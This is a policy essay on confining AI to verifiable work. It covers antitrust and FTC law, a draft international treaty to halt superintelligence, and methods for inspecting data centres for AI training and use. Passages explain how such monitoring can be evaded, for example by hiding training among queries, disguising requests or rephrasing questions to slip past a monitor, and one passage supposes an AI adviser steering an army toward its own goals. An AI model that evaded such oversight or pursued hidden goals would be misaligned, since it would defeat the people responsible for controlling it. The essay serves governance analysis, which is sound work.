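Developers that agreed to confine their AI to verifiable work could reply that ordinary cartels restrict output to earn more, whereas each of them would earn 60 instead of 100. That loss would be good evidence that they weren't plotting to raise profits, but it wouldn't help them if the court refused to consider their reasons. It would also be less convincing if the rule kept out new competitors, a concern raised in The American Conservative, because established developers might then earn back more than they gave up.

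The legal risk depends on how developers arrange their promises. If each developer decides for itself, there is no agreement to prosecute, but there is also no commitment to which it can hold its rivals. Felstead describes a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett for pauses triggered by tests. In one version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, an arrangement that is easier to defend than a direct agreement between developers. Developers could use a similar arrangement for confinement, with the auditor keeping the list of permitted uses. A court might still treat this as a joint restriction, because every developer would be withholding the same products under the same list.

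Notification, verification and penalties make an agreement more likely to last, but they also help a prosecutor prove that it exists. Trump's signature on the accord would not remove the antitrust risk if the companies used their regular meetings to agree on limits. State attorneys general can bring their own cases whatever federal officials decide, and private plaintiffs can win three times their losses. Felstead argued in Lawfare in March that fear of such cases discourages developers from working together on safety. His longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), explores how antitrust policy could allow such cooperation without giving up its core principles.

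The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share federal antitrust enforcement, have opened an inquiry into their guidance on cooperation between competitors. New guidance could explain when the agencies would consider an agreement's safety reasons. A law that required confinement would solve the antitrust problem more completely, because companies that obey a legal duty aren't conspiring, but Felstead thinks Congress is the least likely to act soon.

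### When a company breaks its word

The FTC can also act under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deceptive practices. The commission has long used it against companies that broke their published privacy promises. It has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to their decisions. A first violation usually leads to an order about future conduct, and breaking the order can lead to large fines. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating an earlier privacy order.

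This power suits claims about what a company is doing now. If a developer told hospitals that its best model was available only for verifiable work, but offered the same model to banks for strategy advice, the FTC could argue that the developer had deceived the hospitals. A statement that a company hopes to confine its models would be much harder to enforce. Anthropic's old pledge would be too, because the company had reserved the right to change its policy and announced the change before any model had triggered a pause.

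A developer could therefore lawfully end a confinement promise by announcing that it no longer applied. A large buyer could get firmer protection by writing the promise into a multi-year contract, with a fixed payment if the developer broke it. But the payment would have to outweigh the new sales the developer could make by breaking the promise, and the developer might refuse to sign.

The FTC is already investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over what they disclosed about incidents involving their agents and how they contained them, according to AI Central. AI Central also reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has described the companies' safety campaign as a strategy to shut out competitors. He might therefore be as suspicious of developers that jointly kept a confinement promise as of one that broke it.

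## A treaty: the draft agreement on superintelligence and the problem of inspecting use

A government can bind every developer on its territory without the antitrust risk. But a government that confined its own AI to verifiable work would want proof that its rivals had done the same. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) worked out how states might get such proof for a different set of limits. They belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation that wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence.

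The draft agreement on superintelligence would have the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The halt might last for decades. The draft limits what states build but leaves them largely free to use the AI they already have. A confinement rule would instead limit use and let developers keep building. Negotiators could borrow many of the draft's mechanisms for a confinement treaty, but they would have to extend them to the use of AI, which is the hardest activity to inspect.

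### Limits on training and research

The draft measures training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs.

| Size of training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Developer submits its code and data; American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve in writing |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from special exceptions |

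These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about three times as much computing to train as the ban allows. States could keep using larger models from before the treaty, but could add at most 10^23 FLOP of further training.

To enforce the limits, states would have 120 days to move every cluster equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips into declared, monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, so Scher and colleagues accept the risk of leaving such clusters unmonitored.

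That risk would grow if researchers kept finding better methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, 16 unmonitored chips could do in 81 days what once took them two years. The draft therefore also bans research into better training methods for general models, training spread across many small sites, and more efficient AI chips.

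The draft treaty makes exceptions for narrow applications. Researchers could keep developing AI for purposes such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, and the treaty's technical body could approve unusually large training runs for self-driving cars or medicine. These exceptions depend on how general a system is, not on whether anyone can check its work, so they differ from a rule confining AI to verifiable domains. The draft would allow a narrow medical model to recommend a treatment whose effects take ten years to show, but it would ban a large new general model even if people used it only for proofs that a program can check.

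A general could also ask any existing model how to win a war, because the draft doesn't restrict that use.

### Inspectors and informants

Inspectors would continuously monitor the declared facilities, using tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power and network traffic. If inspectors couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year of suspected secret sites in each country. The country has 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and meanwhile other states may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. But every member of the treaty's executive council, at first the United States and China, must consent to each inspection, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues use as a model, an inspection goes ahead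 unless three quarters of the council vote against it.

The draft also relies on informants. States would have to protect anyone who reported a violation in good faith, along with their family. Employers could not enforce secrecy agreements against them, and other countries would offer them asylum and safe travel.

Relying on insiders to report violations should work better for training than for use, because training involves more people. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5 lists 470 contributors. If each of 470 people independently had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation in a given year, the chance that at least one would report it is 99 per cent. For 12 officers secretly using AI to plan a campaign, the chance is 11 per cent.

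### Why use is harder to inspect than training

A training run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the draft's limit, would occupy about 11,700 H100s for 100 days, running at half their top speed. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with about 10,000 such chips from its size and electricity use, but expect the search to become quite difficult below 100 chips.

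Strategic advice takes far less computation. Suppose a model uses 200 billion parameters for each token and produces 50,000 tokens, mostly private reasoning, to write one strategic memo. That takes about 2 × 10^16 FLOP, or less than two minutes on one H100 running at a tenth of its top speed. The 16 chips that the draft leaves unmonitored could produce more than 13,000 such memos a day. They also have enough memory to hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter.

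Training also leaves traces in the hardware and its power use. The chips have to exchange large updates and work in step, so they need fast connections and draw power in a regular rhythm. When a model answers questions, the chips do much the same arithmetic whether the question is about a blockade or a recipe. An inspector would have to read the text to tell the difference, and an officer can disguise the request, as the furniture retailer did by asking for a program.

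Even if inspectors can read the text a model processes, they may not be able to tell whether its use follows the rule. The moderate rule requires an analyst to compare a translated call with the recording, and inspectors at the data centre can't see whether anyone does this check.

Inspectors also have more time to stop training than to stop use. They can stop a 100-day training run if they discover it in its first week, but if they discover an AI-written strategic memo a week late, the general it was written for will already have read it.

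Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it is much easier to check that nobody is building a new AI system than that nobody is using an existing one dangerously. Scher also raised the difficulty of telling benign AI work from dangerous work in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025). In August 2025, this gap was tolerable because existing models didn't seem able to do much towards creating superintelligence. The draft also states that if a model could cause a catastrophe through use alone, governments would have to control use as well as training. OpenAI has since classed GPT-6 Astra as having critical hacking abilities, and both OpenAI and Anthropic report that AI does much of their research. A treaty negotiated now would probably need some control of use even if its only aim were to prevent superintelligence.

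### What instruments in a data centre can prove

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre records what its chips do and shows that too little chip time is left over for a violation. Suppose a centre with 10,000 H100s can account for 235,000 of its 240,000 chip-hours a day. The missing 5,000 a day would be enough to exceed the threshold for the draft's training ban in 56 days. On the same assumptions as before, one day's missing hours could also produce about 178,000 strategic memos. Nearly complete records can therefore rule out a large training run but not secret advice.

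Inspectors would also have to test whether the records were true. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests re-running random segments of the recorded work to see whether the results roughly match the records. If a hidden training run used a tenth of the chip time, the operator would have to invent records for that tenth, and inspectors who re-ran 50 random segments would have a 99.5 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

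An operator that sold strategic advice could truthfully record that its chips had answered questions with a particular model, and a re-run would confirm the record. To find the forbidden work, inspectors would have to read the questions. If one question in 100,000 asked for strategic advice, they would need to read about 300,000 for a 95 per cent chance of finding one, which would take 10,000 hours at two minutes each.

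Power and current readings have a similar limit, since neither would show what a query was about. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes using a meter outside the chips to look for the rhythm of training in a data centre whose operator claims only to answer queries. The meter detected most long training runs within a day, although operators tried many ways of hiding them. Only varying the real amount of work in each training step made the runs harder to detect. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current an Nvidia H200 draws during training, while answering queries, and when training is hidden among queries.

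The power test lets inspectors keep checking the data without raising the overall chance of a false alarm at a site above a limit they choose beforehand. But with a 5 per cent limit and 1,000 honest sites, up to about 50 could eventually come under suspicion.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that records a fingerprint of everything entering and leaving a data centre. The fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from the data. It changes if the data changes, and nobody can practically reconstruct the data from it. The operator can later show inspectors its declared work, and they can check whether it accounts for the traffic. The proposal explicitly leaves out which work to allow and whether the declared work complies, and enforcing a confinement rule would require answers to both questions.

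The table compares these methods with limits on the connections between chips.

| Method | What it can show | What the state has to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Too little chip time is missing for a large training run | How many chips it has, where they are and how busy they are |
| Re-running samples | The recorded work really ran | Models, code and queries, at a site both sides trust |
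| Power and current meters | No large training run is hidden among queries | When the chips are busy and with what kind of work |
| Traffic fingerprints | Declared work accounts for all the traffic | Its timing and volume, and any content inspectors ask to see |
| Slow links between groups of chips | The groups can answer queries but can't easily train a model together | The layout of the data centre |

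Even the less intrusive methods could expose secrets. A late-night burst of activity at an intelligence agency's data centre might warn a rival of an operation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls a computing site that all parties trust "a tall order", because the site must not leak the work that inspectors re-run there. It also predicts that better algorithms and distributed training will make other methods easier to cheat, and concludes that verification appears difficult.

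### What a confinement treaty would have to add

Inspectors under the draft agreement look for prohibited training. A confinement treaty would also have to define prohibited use, probably with a list of permitted tasks and a body to settle disputes about them. It would need to cover small clusters too, since 16 chips can run a very capable model.

States might find it easier to control where the most capable models are than to find every small cluster. They could require developers to keep those models inside declared facilities and connect the facilities to the outside only through slow links. A 10-megabit-per-second link could send about 60 memos a second, at 20 kilobytes each, but would take nine days to copy out a trillion-parameter model. Inspectors would have a good chance of noticing such a long transfer. They would still have to search people for storage devices, and the approach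 wouldn't work for open-weight models.

Someone would have to examine the queries made inside the declared facilities. The draft allows lighter physical inspection at facilities that matter for national security, which makes it easier for armed forces to accept. But the most important strategic advice would come from those facilities. A confinement treaty with the same concession would therefore restrict civilian users more effectively than military ones. Without the concession, each country's military would have to show its plans to its main rival.

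A program could read the queries instead and report only how many looked forbidden. Both states would have to examine the program to be sure that it worked and didn't leak anything. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) notes that an adversary will trust a monitoring tool only if its workings are transparent, but that transparency also makes it easier to tamper with. A state that knew how the program recognised strategic questions could learn to phrase them differently.

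Under the moderate rule, inspectors would also need evidence that competent people had checked the output. Inspectors could test this by planting false recommendations, as with California's law on firing, but few armies would let a foreign inspector put false intelligence into their planning.

A simpler ban would be easier to enforce. Emery‑Xu and colleagues argue that the more finely a treaty separates acceptable from unacceptable uses, the less likely inspectors are to detect cheating in time. They cite the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, a 1946 American plan for the international control of atomic energy. The report's unanimous conclusion was that inspection alone offered no prospect of security. It predicted that disputes over which uses were acceptable would doom such a system, and proposed giving an international body control of the dangerous materials instead. A confinement rule depends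 on the kind of distinction between uses that the report judged states unable to police.

### Whether major powers have ever done this

Emery‑Xu and colleagues also find no clear historical example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology for which they had no ready substitute. Smaller states have given up nuclear weapons, but often under the protection of states that kept them. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned placing nuclear weapons in space, where they had little military use at the time. The United States signed a treaty limiting missile defences in 1972, when they worked badly, and withdrew once they looked more promising.

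In the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, the major powers agreed not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, even though the convention has no provisions for verification. Emery‑Xu and colleagues say states signed because they didn't regard violations as a critical threat. The major powers already had nuclear weapons, and British analysts thought biological weapons had a "negligible additional deterrent effect next to the megaton bomb". Biological weapons could also harm the side that used them.

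The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that used a civilian pharmaceutical business as cover. In 1979, anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

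Like a confinement rule, the convention bans purposes. A state may grow dangerous germs for peaceful or protective reasons, and the same equipment can produce a vaccine or a weapon. The Soviet programme was therefore an early case of relabelling, and its true scale went undetected for well over a decade. Pasechnik's defection supports the draft's provisions for informants, but an informant who came forward that late would be of little use for AI, where a lead of a few months matters.

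The Soviet case is in one way worse for a treaty than the historical argument suggests, because the Soviet Union cheated even though it had nuclear weapons as a substitute. But the United States ended its offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, before the convention existed, so a major power can give up a weapon without knowing that its rivals will do the same.

The lack of a historical precedent is only moderate evidence that a treaty would fail. If states give something up, people can always say afterwards that they didn't really need it, which makes a counterexample hard to find. Few powerful new weapons have also appeared since governments began negotiating arms control.

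For now, human planners can do the same work as AI advisers and may do it better. This suggests that states would accept a confinement rule most easily while AI advice is poor. The rule would be hardest to keep once AI advice became much better than human advice, and states might then withdraw, as the United States withdrew from the missile-defence treaty.

### Fear of losing control, and the threat of sabotage

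The case for a treaty is that AI could endanger the state that builds it. Scher and colleagues argue that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, so a government that understood this would see no gain in cheating. In the two-developer example, an agreement could hold only if both sides valued safety enough, and a shared fear of losing control would make them value it more.

A confinement rule could appeal more directly to self-interest. A general who suspects that an AI adviser is steering the army toward its own goals should stop listening to it, even if the rival's general keeps using one. But this appeal lasts only as long as the suspicion, and after a year of advice that seemed good, officers would probably trust the system more, whether or not they should.

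States could also deter each other with threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state which saw a rival racing for dominance in AI would sabotage the rival's project by hacking it or, if that failed, by attacking its data centres. States that expected this response would have little reason to race. The paper calls this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

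The MIRI draft would write a similar threat into law. A state could hack, seize or bomb AI facilities to stop the development of superintelligence, either after sanctions and other milder measures or immediately in an emergency. Other members would agree not to treat a measured attack as an act of aggression. The United States seems very unlikely to keep that promise if Chinese missiles hit a data centre in Texas. An attack based on a false alarm could also start the kind of war the treaty is meant to prevent.

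The threat of sabotage could support a limit on building more capable systems, but it would do little to enforce a rule about how people use them. A rival can see a large data centre being built and has months to decide whether to act. It would have trouble even finding 16 chips in the basement of a defence ministry, and the officers there could soon replace them. It is also not believable that one nuclear power would bomb another's data centre because somebody there had asked an AI for a negotiating plan.

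### Where the American and Chinese governments stand

Neither government has proposed limits like these. At a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He also said the technology had "some bad elements" and that people had to be careful with it.

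China is more willing to talk about international rules, but it wants a different arrangement from the draft's. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that a foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI. The draft, by contrast, would give the United States and China most of the control.

The United States and China have been moving towards limited cooperation. In 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. At their September summit in Washington they set up the dialogue and agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*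 describes this as part of an eight-point consensus, alongside a $30 billion deal to cut tariffs. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces the statements in which both governments promised a further exchange by or in November.

The incident channel would require much less than a treaty. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says each country must first make its own companies report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on which incidents were serious enough to pass on. He suggests that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent got into a government health data portal, which is the kind of incident such a system could have reported.

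Scher and colleagues include hotlines among the steps governments could take now to prepare for a treaty. But a hotline relies on a state choosing to report its own accident, which it may want to do if it needs help. No state has a similar reason to report that its officers have been asking AI for war plans. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most current relations allow. The United States is ahead in AI, he says, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither side has an obvious reason to accept a freeze.

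By 11 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was describing the dialogue as under way. He expected the two sides to share methods of testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and reports of the meeting describe an understanding on military AI but no separate session of the dialogue.

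Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". VOA reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. China's state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the countries to work together to keep AI under human control.

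Even a written version would permit most of what a confinement rule forbids. An AI system could assess the enemy, plan the campaign and recommend when to attack, as long as a person approved the attack. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders could come to rely on AI recommendations under the pressure of war.
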